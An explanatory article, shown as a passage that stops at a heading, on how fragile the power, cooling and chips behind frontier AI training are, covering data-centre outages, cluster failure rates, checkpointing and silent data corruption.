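# How fragile are the data centres and chip fabs behind frontier AI?

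## The machines, and what it means to call them fragile

Frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, run on specialised chips in very large data centres. A data centre is a building or group of buildings that powers, cools and connects computers. The most important chips in an AI data centre are accelerators, which do the arithmetic of training and running models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia; Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A small number of factories, known as fabs, make all of these accelerators.

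Data centres and fabs both need steady conditions. A dip in the supply voltage can stop a data centre, and an impure chemical can spoil a fab's work. The word "fragile" covers several different properties, and a machine can have one without the others. Which of these properties is meant matters for two conclusions that some people draw: that AI systems will depend on human technicians for a long time, whatever else those systems learn to do, and that AI computing would be easy to disable.

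### From the grid to the chip, and from the chip to the air

An AI data centre gets its electricity from the public grid, from power plants on the site, or from both. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas-fired generation and connect to the grid later, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by the research group Epoch AI. Grid power first passes through a substation, where transformers lower the high voltage used on long-distance lines. It then goes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics. If the grid fails, the UPS immediately powers the site until the backup generators, usually diesel, have started.

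The voltage keeps falling on the way to the chip. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traces it from a supply of several thousand volts to about 480 volts of alternating current inside the site. Power supplies in or beside the rack, the cabinet that holds the computers, convert this to direct current, conventionally at 48 volts. Converters on each tray of chips lower it to about 12 volts, and a last set next to the processor lowers it to about 1 volt.

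Power is voltage multiplied by current, so delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. This has become a problem as racks draw more power. Nvidia's widely used NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Designers now expect racks that draw a megawatt (1,000 kilowatts). Such a rack would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts but only 1,250 at 800 volts, so the industry is moving to 800 volts.

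Nearly all of this power ends up as heat, and moving air can't remove it fast enough from such a small space. The usual alternative, described in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026), is to put a metal cold plate directly on each processor and run liquid through it. The warmed liquid flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), where a heat exchanger transfers its heat to a separate water loop that serves the whole building. A chiller (a large refrigeration machine), a cooling tower (which evaporates water) or a dry cooler (which blows outside air over pipes) then releases the heat outdoors. In one design the paper models, the building's water arrives at 45°C and the coolant enters the rack at 47°C. About 5% of the processors' heat still escapes into the room, so the site also needs some air cooling.

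Power and cooling depend on each other. Pumps, fans and chillers run on electricity, and the chips can keep running only while the cooling system removes their heat.

### The size of the largest sites, and the source of their chips

According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026), a large data centre drew less than 100 megawatts before the AI boom. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest AI site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, followed at 1,037 megawatts, and Stargate Abilene at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

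These figures are for IT power, the capacity that the computing hardware alone requires. Cooling and electrical losses add another 20 to 50%, which would put Colossus 2 between 1.5 and 1.9 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI estimates the figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about four in five of these estimates are likely to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The same ranking, from 6 November, still had Colossus 2 in second place at 946 megawatts, so any list of this kind goes out of date within weeks. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,260 megawatts of IT power in 2028.

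A fab makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. It builds up the circuits of many chips on each wafer in layers. For each layer, it lays down material, prints a pattern on it with light and etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. This takes hundreds of steps over several months, in rooms with almost no dust. The largest fabs draw several hundred megawatts of power. Most companies that design accelerators don't own a fab and order their chips from a manufacturer, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. A packaging plant tests the finished wafers, cuts them up and mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come from other fabs. Server makers then fit the packages onto boards and into racks, which go to the data centre.

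### Five meanings of "fragile"

Equipment is fragile in the first sense if it works as intended only within a narrow range of conditions, called its operating window. The same site can have a wide window for one condition and a narrow one for another. The window for coolant temperature is wide. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) gives 20°C to 45°C as the usual range at the rack inlet, and engineers have shown that 50°C can work. Operators have to watch the margin, which is the distance between normal conditions and the edge of the window. Warm coolant saves energy because the site can shed heat without running chillers. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with dry coolers, a coolant temperature of 49°C would allow this almost all year in every climate zone. But raising the coolant temperature from 30°C to 45°C removes a 15-degree margin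 below the usual upper limit.

Fragility can also mean frequent interruption. Engineers measure this by the mean time to failure, the average time a part or system runs before it fails. A short mean time to failure does not prove bad design. Bashir and colleagues write that electricity companies try to prevent failures, while computing companies accept unreliable parts and write software that works around them.

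An interruption ends when conditions return to normal, but lasting damage needs a repair or a new part. A breaker that has opened only needs a reset, while someone has to build and deliver a replacement for a burnt-out transformer.

Recovery can be slow even when little has broken. On 19 July 2022, cooling systems at a Google data centre in London failed in extreme heat, and engineers switched off the servers to protect them. Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) reports that technicians repaired the cooling about four hours after the shutdown. The cloud services were restored 18 hours after the shutdown, except for a small remainder that took 35 hours. Engineers started the underlying services in a careful order. About 0.6% of the virtual machines (the simulated computers that customers rent) in the affected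 zone ran into conflicts in Google's control software, which staff had to resolve by hand.

The last meaning is common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many separate units fail at once. The London site had several cooling systems so that it could survive the loss of one, and they failed together.

### Why spare equipment sometimes fails to help

Spare equipment of this kind is called redundancy, and it means the other units can carry on when one fails. A data centre may have one more pump than it needs, or two complete power systems that can each carry the full load.

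Redundancy helps because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Suppose a site has two cooling units, either of which is enough, and each is out of action 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are out together 0.01% of the time, which is less than an hour a year. If a shared cause, such as a heatwave, also disables both 0.1% of the time, the site loses nearly nine hours of cooling a year to that cause alone. A third identical unit would cut the losses from independent failures to about half a minute a year, but it would not reduce the nine hours lost to the shared cause.

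The numbers in that example are invented, but the effect is well known in other industries. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists temperature, vibration, contaminants, miscalibration and poor maintenance among the typical shared causes, and warns that reliability calculations that omit them can badly underestimate the risk. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, considers preventing common cause failures very important to plant safety and draws particular attention to highly redundant systems. This makes sense because independent failures almost never disable a whole system that has many spares, so shared causes make up most of the remaining risk.

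Real outages are more complicated than the arithmetic. On 15 July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop reached a data centre that Google uses in the Netherlands, and the breakers on both of its grid feeds opened (Google Cloud, 2026). The backup power system on one side took over without a break, but the one on the other side did not, because some of its electrical components had failed. Automatic switches then moved two rows of machines to the working side, but a third row overloaded a breaker and lost power. The voltage drop had also disabled the controller for the chillers. The water pumps stopped and did not restart, and the chillers, which still had power, shut down because no water was flowing. The second cooling system was out of use because of building work. The room reached 44°C within about two hours, and services were interrupted for almost 15 hours in all.

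Only part of this was common-mode failure in the strict sense. The voltage drop hit both feeds and the cooling at once, but the faulty backup system, the overloaded row and the building work were separate weaknesses that had done no harm until then. When a shared cause means that all the backups are needed at the same moment, any that don't work are exposed. Neither the Dutch nor the British outage was at a large AI training site, though the power and cooling equipment was of the same general kind as at those sites.

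### Many short failures or one long one

A common way to combine frequency and recovery is availability, the share of time for which a system works:

availability = uptime / (uptime + recovery time)

In a very large training cluster, thousands of accelerators work in step on a single model, and in the usual arrangement one failure stops them all. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a paper from Meta (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, or 80 a day, and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes. If every recovery took the full 10 minutes, the cluster would do 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, an availability of 44%, and would lose about 4,900 hours over a full year.

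The other case is a factory that runs for five years, stops, and needs three months to return to normal output. These figures are assumptions, chosen to make the comparison clear. The factory is available for 60 months out of 63, or 95% of the time, and loses about 420 hours a year on average. By this measure, the cluster is far worse.

The factory is the greater worry for anyone who depends on the output. The cluster loses ten minutes at a time, 80 times a day, so its losses average out. A job that needs 40 days of computing takes 90, and the owner can plan for the delay or reduce it. Meta's engineers reduced it by restarting only the part of the cluster that had failed, which raised the share of useful time to 80%. The factory's customers get everything they ordered for five years and then nothing for three months. A customer with one month's stock goes without for two months, unless another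 factory has spare capacity.

Availability depends only on the ratio of uptime to recovery time, so it doesn't show how long each outage lasts. A factory that stops for six months once in ten years is available 95% of the time, and so is a system that stops for three months once in five years. A cluster of about 32,000 GPUs at Meta had nearly the same availability, spending 95 to 97% of its time on useful training, though its outages can be over in minutes.

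The rate of rare failures is also hard to estimate from experience. If a factory's stoppages come at random, on average once every five years, it has about a one in seven chance of running for a decade without one, so ten good years are weak evidence that a factory is safe.

The harm from a fab stoppage is limited, however, because accelerators already in use keep working. The stoppage cuts off the supply of additional and replacement chips, so a long one slows the growth of AI computing well before it reduces the amount in use.

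### Equipment that switches itself off

In both Google outages, protective devices or engineers switched off much of the hardware. In the Netherlands, six storage clusters shut down automatically when they became too hot, and staff later turned off the other machines they could still reach. It would be odd to call such equipment fragile in the sense of easily damaged. After the cooling returned, the customers' systems came back in working order, and Google Cloud lists the backup power unit that failed at the start as the part still needing repair.

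This kind of protection interrupts service to avoid damage. That is usually a good trade, since 15 hours without service is much less harmful than months of waiting for new hardware. But to be safe, equipment has to shut off some way before the point of damage, so some shutdowns will turn out to have been unnecessary. Units with the same limit will also tend to shut off together. Google Cloud names both the voltage drop and the action of the grid breakers as the root cause of the Dutch outage. The breakers were there to protect the site, but when both of them opened, they cut off both of its feeds.

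The equipment was well protected against damage and, partly for that reason, easy to interrupt. How often machines shut down is a poor measure of how easily they break. Judging that requires knowing how many parts staff had to replace afterwards and how long the replacements took to arrive.

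## Why one failed part stops a training run

Training a frontier model is a single long computation that engineers split among thousands of accelerators, and each accelerator depends on all the others. The largest models have too many parameters, the numbers that training gradually adjusts, to fit on one accelerator, so a group of accelerators holds one copy of the model between them. A big run has several such groups, called replicas, and each works on different data. Salpekar and colleagues tested their method at Meta on about 98,000 GPUs, using 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each to train a model with several trillion parameters.

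The run then repeats the same step many thousands of times:

1. Each replica takes a batch of data and computes how well its copy of the model predicts it.
2. Each replica works backwards through the model to find how a small change in every parameter would improve the prediction. The results are called gradients.
3. The replicas exchange their gradients and add them up, so that all of them hold the same total.
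4. Every accelerator uses the total to update its share of the parameters. The copies are identical again, and the next step begins.

In Meta's cluster, a step takes about 20 seconds. The sum in the third stage needs a contribution from every replica, and the GPUs inside a replica also pass partial results to each other throughout the step. If one GPU stops, its replica can't finish, the other replicas can't complete the sum, and tens of thousands of healthy GPUs sit idle. Engineers call this synchronous training.

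Engineers usually stop the whole job, replace the faulty machine and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. The cluster also has to rebuild all its connections, because the communication software normally needs a fixed list of machines from the start. Engineers accept this because it keeps every copy of the model the same. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes this as choosing consistency over availability.

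### Why larger clusters fail more often

Suppose that a part fails at random, on average once every m hours. Its chance of surviving for t hours is e^(−t/m). A synchronous job with N such parts continues only if all of them survive. If the failures are independent, the chances multiply, and the job survives for t hours with probability e^(−Nt/m). A single part with a mean time to failure of m/N would have exactly the same chance, so:

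mean time to failure of the job = mean time to failure of one part / number of parts

Doubling the number of parts therefore halves the time between failures. Douillard and colleagues use this formula in their simulations, with the deliberately harsh assumption that each chip causes one interruption a year. A job on 150,000 chips would then stop every three and a half minutes, and one on 1.2 million chips every 26 seconds.

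Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a recurring Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, a single server interrupts training about once every 435 days. Servers usually have eight GPUs, so that is one interruption per GPU about every nine and a half years. But the job used about 4,000 servers, so it stopped roughly nine times a day.

The formula works for scaling up one fleet of machines, but not for comparing different fleets. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs at Meta and 2.7 hours for the 16,000-GPU run that produced the Llama 3 model. If the parts had been equally reliable, the Llama 3 run, which was about 16 times as large, would have failed about every half hour.

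### What fails, and how often

Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The full breakdown is as follows:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory on the GPU | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal data links, such as GPUs and drives | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
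| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Faults in the operating system's core | 39 | 5.8% |
| Server reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors, including wrong results that raise no alarm | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Other memory, cooling, thermal parts and unknown causes | 20 | 2.9% |

The order of these causes changes quickly. Faulty GPU computation was the most common cause until Meta's engineers dealt with specific faults and became stricter about removing faulty GPUs. Problems with devices on the internal links went from negligible in an earlier version of the job to the second-largest cause, partly because of a firmware bug in the drives. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions, but the table counts events, not hours, so a cooling failure that closed a building for a day would count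 the same as a reboot.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. The run used up to 16,384 GPUs, or 2,048 servers, so there were 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, was above 90%, compared with 95 to 97% on the later job.

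*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on two training jobs on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The first lasted three months and reached up to 97% effective training time. ByteDance's system resolved 175 incidents during that job, 20 of which were planned changes to code or data. The second job trained a newer type of model for one month and had 125 incidents, including 31 planned changes. Incidents were more frequent partly because the newer model needed many custom software optimisations that had to be reversed or corrected.

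The smallest cluster with a detailed record had 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 63 servers. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 17 failures there in 55 days. The most common type, with five cases, was an error in the links between GPUs in the same server.

| Job or cluster | Servers | Period | Unplanned interruptions | Per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 2,048 | 54 days | 419 | 3.8 |
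| Meta, later job | about 4,000 | not stated | 678 | 2.3 |
| ByteDance, first job | 1,200 | 3 months | 155 | 1.4 |
| ByteDance, second job | 1,200 | 1 month | 94 | 2.6 |
| B200 cluster | 63 | 55 days | 17 | 4.9 |

The first two rows may show a real 40% improvement at Meta, since the engineers did remove some causes of failure, but the comparison is weak. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 GPUs in which the failure rate varied by a factor of seven over time, so two periods can differ a lot without any lasting change. The companies also count different things. ByteDance's figures include interruptions caused by faulty code, and the count for the B200 cluster includes servers that only became slow. With just 17 events, that cluster's true rate could be anywhere between about 3 and 8. Across different companies and generations of chip, the records show rates of the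 same order of magnitude, a few interruptions per 1,000 servers per day.

At Meta's rate of 2.3, a job on 100,000 GPUs, or 12,500 servers, would stop about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes. The 18-minute figure given earlier, also from Salpekar and colleagues, implies nearly three times as many failures. The additional failures might come from the network, because a job this large extends over several buildings. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) lends the higher rate some support by citing a projection of one failure every 0.23 hours (14 minutes) on 131,072 GPUs, which is equivalent to one every 18 minutes on 100,000. Fifty minutes is therefore optimistic, but it makes the checkpoint arithmetic easy to follow.

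### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but saving too rarely means that each failure destroys more work. If a save takes δ minutes and the run saves every T minutes, it spends a share δ/T of its time on saving. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 minutes of work. With a mean time to failure of M minutes, this costs a share T/(2M). The total is

share of time lost = δ/T + T/(2M)

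The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the Young-Daly rule:

best interval = √(2 × checkpoint time × mean time to failure)

If a checkpoint takes one minute to save and a failure occurs every 50 minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 1 × 50) = 10 minutes. At that interval, the run spends 10% of its time saving and another 10% redoing lost work, for a total loss of about 20%. Restarts take roughly another 20% if each lasts 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, the best interval falls to 6 minutes and the loss before restarts rises to 33%. The 44% availability calculated earlier for Meta's 100,000-GPU case included only the time lost to restarts, so one-minute saves and repeated work would lower it further.

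By the same arithmetic, a small cluster loses much less time. Lablup estimated a mean time to failure of 56.2 hours for jobs on 60 of its servers, and a save took about 18 seconds, so the rule gives an interval of 45 minutes. For most of the run the operators saved every 133 minutes, three times the recommended interval, and the estimated loss was still only 2.2%, compared with 1.3% at the optimum. Across 23 abnormal terminations, the average actual loss was 0.98 hours of work. Some terminations came just after a save and lost almost nothing, while others lost two or three hours.

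### Spare machines and copies in memory

Salpekar and colleagues timed the several operations in a restart as the cluster grew. Finding a replacement machine can take up to five minutes if the job has to return all its GPUs to the company's pool and request them again. Rebuilding the connections takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes instead of 20 seconds, because the software has to prepare data and compile code.

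Spare machines cut the first of these delays. ByteDance's spares have already passed their health checks and loaded their software, so they can join as soon as the system removes a faulty machine. A job needs only a few, because independent failures rarely coincide. Wan and colleagues estimate how many machines are likely to fail at the same time and keep enough spares for 99% of cases, which comes to four for a job on 1,024 machines. The estimate doesn't cover failures with a shared cause, such as a failed network switch, which can take 32 machines offline at once. The job then has to wait while the system prepares 28 more.

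Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for a job that needed exactly 60, and operators often used the spares to keep suspect machines out of the job. Once, staff replaced some hardware but nobody renewed the GPU software licences, so the repaired servers couldn't join. The system tried and failed for hours to restart the job, although the hardware was ready.

Keeping copies in memory makes both saving and reloading faster. Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), describes a run that kept several copies of the model's state in memory and recovered directly from an intact one. ByteDance's system copies each machine's state into the memory of another machine after every step. The second machine is outside the groups that the first works with most closely, so the data survives even if a whole group fails. On 16,384 GPUs, each save held up training for 0.02 seconds. In the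 example above, with a failure every 50 minutes, saving this way after every 20-second step would reduce the loss from 20% to less than half a percent.

Most of the lost time then comes from the restart itself, which is hard to shorten. Kim and colleagues trained a model on 64 GPUs with both in-memory checkpoints and prepared spares, and recovery still took 88 seconds. Setting up the replacement and loading the checkpoint took 35 seconds, and repeating lost work took 53. Their own system, Leto, keeps the working state on the GPU outside the process that crashed, and a second process is ready to take over. It recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best alternative they tested, but it works only when the hardware is still usable. How often the hardware remains usable after a failure is uncertain. At ByteDance, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs,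 while the share was 73% in a study of 256 GPUs that Kim and colleagues cite.

### Continuing without the failed group

A more ambitious approach is to let the healthy replicas carry on. In Salpekar and colleagues' method, a replica that receives nothing from another for 60 seconds treats it as failed. The remaining 11 drop it from the exchange, repeat the interrupted step if necessary and continue. Meanwhile, the failed replica restarts on a new machine and copies the latest state from a healthy replica's memory. That copy is one step behind by the time it arrives, so the returning replica contributes a gradient of zero to the current step, which leaves the sum unchanged. It then receives the sum and applies the same update as the others, which makes it identical to them.

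The engineers tried this once at full scale by shutting down one replica on purpose. Training stalled for about three minutes, ran at the expected speed on 11 replicas, then stalled for another 100 seconds when the twelfth came back. About 90 seconds of the stalled time was avoidable, caused by a software bug and a mechanism that prevents sudden changes in the site's power draw. Without those problems, the stalls would total about three minutes. The engineers' figure of 80% effective training time assumes this shorter stall in an 18-minute cycle, with 8 minutes at full speed, 3 minutes stalled and 7 minutes at eleven-twelfths of full speed. With the stalls as they occurred in the test, the same calculation gives about 72%, still far above 44%.

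Losing and regaining replicas during training could also harm the finished model. In a test on 256 GPUs, models trained with repeated failures ended up about as good as those trained without them. Nobody has repeated the comparison on 100,000 GPUs, because few companies could afford to train a model at that scale twice.

Google already trains in a similar way. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on those models, describes a run with hardware interruptions several times an hour. When part of the cluster failed, the rest reorganised itself in tens of seconds and continued at about 97% of its normal speed. Waiting for replacements would have taken 10 minutes or more. The TPUs spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went on these reorganisations, and the other half on rare cases in which the reorganisation failed.

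Google's hardware makes it easier to replace failed parts. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes clusters built from blocks of 64 chips. Optical switches connect the blocks, using tiny movable mirrors to redirect beams of light, so software can join any healthy blocks into one machine without anyone moving a cable. A full cluster of Ironwood, a recent TPU, has 144 blocks. It can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 16 blocks in reserve. Even so, training runs lose some time. 97% of the time was useful for the first Gemini model and 93% for the larger Gemini 2.5 run, which combined clusters in several data centres.

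In these methods the surviving replicas still exchange results at every step, so a failure makes them pause. Douillard and colleagues instead let each group of chips train on its own and send parts of its model to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived without waiting for the rest. In their simulation of 1.2 million chips, a single synchronous job did useful work 27% of the time. Continuing with fewer chips after a failure raised this to 58%, and splitting the job into eight independent groups raised it to 88%.

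The drawback is that the groups' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, though this did little harm in tests. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained under the failures that the simulation predicted for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. The largest model in these tests had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the several trillion in Meta's full-scale run.

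The trend towards linking more GPUs tightly together, as in the 72-GPU racks described earlier, works against all of this. Some ways of dividing a model need every GPU in such a group, so one failure also stops the healthy GPUs from doing that work. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* shows that a single failure therefore puts more of the cluster out of use when the groups are larger. Its simulation assumes that replacing a failed GPU takes three to five days, so several groups can be incomplete at the same time.

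### Parts that slow down without failing

A synchronous step ends when the slowest participant finishes, so a part that still works but has become slow delays all the others. Engineers call such a part a straggler. Like failures, stragglers become more likely as a job uses more servers. If each server were slow 0.01% of the time, independently of the rest, a job with 60 servers would contain a slow one 0.6% of the time, and a job with 12,500 servers would contain one 71% of the time.

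Overheated chips, faulty network cards and ageing optical links can all slow a training run. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, cite measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. In their simulation of 16 GPUs, reducing the capacity of one GPU's link slowed the whole data exchange to the speed of that link. Rerouting data around the link made the exchange up to 7.1 times faster.

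Estimates of the total time lost vary. Lablup cites one study in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow parts and were delayed by 35% on average. Another study it cites found that stragglers affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of all GPU hours, but attributed most of this to uneven division of the work and software pauses rather than faulty hardware. Effective training time may not show these losses, because time spent running at half speed still counts as training.

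Stragglers are also harder to find than failed parts, because they often produce no error message and every machine in the job slows down together. On Lablup's cluster, two servers repeatedly slowed training, and the operators noticed only by comparing the speed of different sessions. Meta's software finds stragglers by comparing how long each GPU waits for the others. The slowest GPU joins each exchange last and so waits the least, which identifies it even among tens of thousands.

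When a job slows down, ByteDance's system compares what the software on every machine is doing, five times at 10-second intervals, and removes the whole group that looks most unusual, without trying to pinpoint the faulty machine. In a 9,600-GPU job, that means removing eight machines, of which six or seven are usually healthy. Wan and colleagues consider this worthwhile because a long search would waste more time on the other 1,192 machines than the job loses by giving up a few healthy ones.

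## Computing errors that raise no alarm

An accelerator can run at full speed, report no fault and still return a wrong number. Engineers call this silent data corruption. It is harder to notice than a part that slows down, because a slowdown delays the job and somebody eventually looks for the cause.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an industry classification that sorts hardware faults by outcome. A fault is benign if the program's output stays the same, and corrected if the hardware finds and repairs the error. If the hardware finds an error that it can't repair, the program usually stops. Corruption is silent when the output is wrong and nothing has detected the error.

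Accelerators protect their memory with error-correcting codes, which are extra bits calculated from the stored data. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) explains the limits of this protection. The usual codes repair one flipped bit and detect two, but can miss three or more. They also protect only data that is already stored. If a circuit multiplies two numbers wrongly, the memory stores the wrong product with a valid code.

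A silent error can still cause a crash later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty GPU at ByteDance that corrupted the data tracking how a model divides up its input. The program crashed a few operations later, with an error message that pointed to correct code. Engineers can spend weeks looking for a software bug behind such errors.

### Why a chip miscalculates

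Some manufacturing defects escape the factory's tests. Other defects appear when weak spots fail in the first months of use, or as the chip wears out. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) explains that a defect can fix a wire permanently at 0 or 1, or slow a circuit down. Each circuit has to finish before the next tick of the chip's clock, and designers leave only a little spare time. A defect that uses up this spare time causes errors only at certain voltages, clock speeds or temperatures.

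Ageing seems to matter a great deal. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of the confirmed cases at ByteDance. Another 35% were detected in the first six months and 40% after about a year. The GPU vendor attributes this to heavy use, which gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Some of the faults may have existed before they were detected, but Zheng and colleagues also found that a faulty GPU usually gets worse.

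The errors are irregular, which makes them hard to reproduce. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026), Lei, Zheng and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every test after a reboot, then failed again a month later.

Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU, using 63 small test programs and three million hours of simulator time. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a detected error or a program that hung. In the silent cases, 51% of the wrong values were zeros, 48% were ordinary-looking numbers, and only 1% were infinite or "not a number" (NaN), which software commonly checks for. The test memory initially held zeros, so many of the zeros probably came from operations that never wrote a result.

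### From one wrong number to the weights

How much a flipped bit matters depends on its position. Training commonly uses a 16-bit format in which eight bits hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Numbering the exponent bits from 0 to 7, a flip of bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by

2^(2^j)

and a flip from 1 to 0 divides it by the same amount. Flipping bit 3 of a gradient of 0.001 turns it into 0.256. Flipping bit 7 turns it into a number with 36 digits.

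Combining the replicas' gradients in effect averages them. Suppose the correct gradient is 0.001 on every replica and one replica reports 0.256. With 12 replicas the average is 0.022, which is 22 times the correct value, but with 1,000 replicas it is only 26% too large. The error in bit 7 is too large for any realistic number of replicas to dilute.

The next safeguard is gradient clipping, which scales down all the gradients if their combined size exceeds a limit. This shrinks the wrong value but also the correct ones, so the step still goes mostly in the wrong direction. If the combined size is infinite, the scaling factor becomes zero and the whole cluster's work on that step is lost.

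The optimizer, the rule that changes the weights (the model's parameters), then uses running averages of past gradients:

change in weight ≈ learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

A huge gradient raises both the top and the bottom of this fraction, which limits the damage. With the settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used, one such gradient moves its weight by only about three times the learning rate in that step. But when they switched off clipping, an infinite gradient made the average squared gradient infinite, so the changes fell to zero and training stalled.

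After the update, every replica holds the same slightly wrong weights, so comparing the replicas no longer reveals the error. The next checkpoint then saves the wrong weights.

### When the error fades and when it lasts

The most direct evidence comes from real faulty hardware. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) took 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both servers in a pair trained the same model on the same data, using software that performs every operation in a fixed order, so any difference between their results came from the fault.

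In one experiment, the researchers corrected each faulty server's results after every block of the model, to count each block's errors separately. Twelve of the 15 servers made errors. On the worst, 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while on some others fewer than one in a billion were. In another experiment, they corrected only the weights, after each training step, and the gradients never deviated by more than 5.1% of their overall size.

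The researchers then let the faulty servers train without correction. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data, stayed almost identical to the healthy server's, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy server's weights. They drifted at similar rates on most servers, even though some servers made errors far more often than others. An error seems to nudge training onto a different path, and training itself then widens the gap.

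A different training path does not necessarily lead to a worse model. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an already trained model, Mistral-7B, on question-answering tasks. On one of these, shuffling the data differently on a healthy server changed 6.7% of the answers, and training on most faulty servers changed fewer. But on one faulty server, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model got every question wrong. Jumps earlier in training did no lasting harm, because the model had time to recover.

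The damage also depends on how often errors occur. Altenbernd and colleagues injected errors into the calculations while training a small model on one GPU. The final loss was 4.30 both without errors and with errors in one step out of 1,000. It rose to 4.33 with errors in one step out of 100, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with errors in every step. Only bit flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Tung and colleagues found that faults flip exponent bits least often, so the most common errors are also the least harmful.

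Tyagi and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments, with 7,664 complete training runs. They simulated defects in the design of Nvidia's H100 chip, recorded how each one changed the chip's output, and reproduced those errors on one of the 16 GPUs training a small model. Depending on the number format, 57 to 76% of runs ended within 1% of the normal perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Errors in up to 1% of steps made no measurable difference.

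Some of the other runs crashed, some had repeated jumps in the loss until training broke down, and some finished with a worse model and no warning. The last outcome is often worse than a crash, because somebody investigates a crash. In one 16-bit format with errors at every opportunity, the median perplexity was 28.58, close to the normal 28.54, but the worst 5% of runs were above 192. In that format, 17% of the smaller model's runs crashed and 11% finished measurably worse. With 8-bit numbers, 42% crashed and only 0.5% finished measurably worse.

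The size of a jump in the loss is a poor guide to lasting harm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of a model in turn. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model draws on, barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting harm. Errors in several other parts caused large jumps that faded.

The effect of silent errors also depends on how stable the training was beforehand. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, trained models on 12 faulty servers. With cautious settings, the worst final loss was 0.17% above that of a healthy server. With a learning rate ten times as high, five servers did clearly worse, and training on one of them broke down. On healthy hardware, that higher rate gave the best result of all, so the settings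 an engineer would prefer can also be the most vulnerable.

### How often it happens

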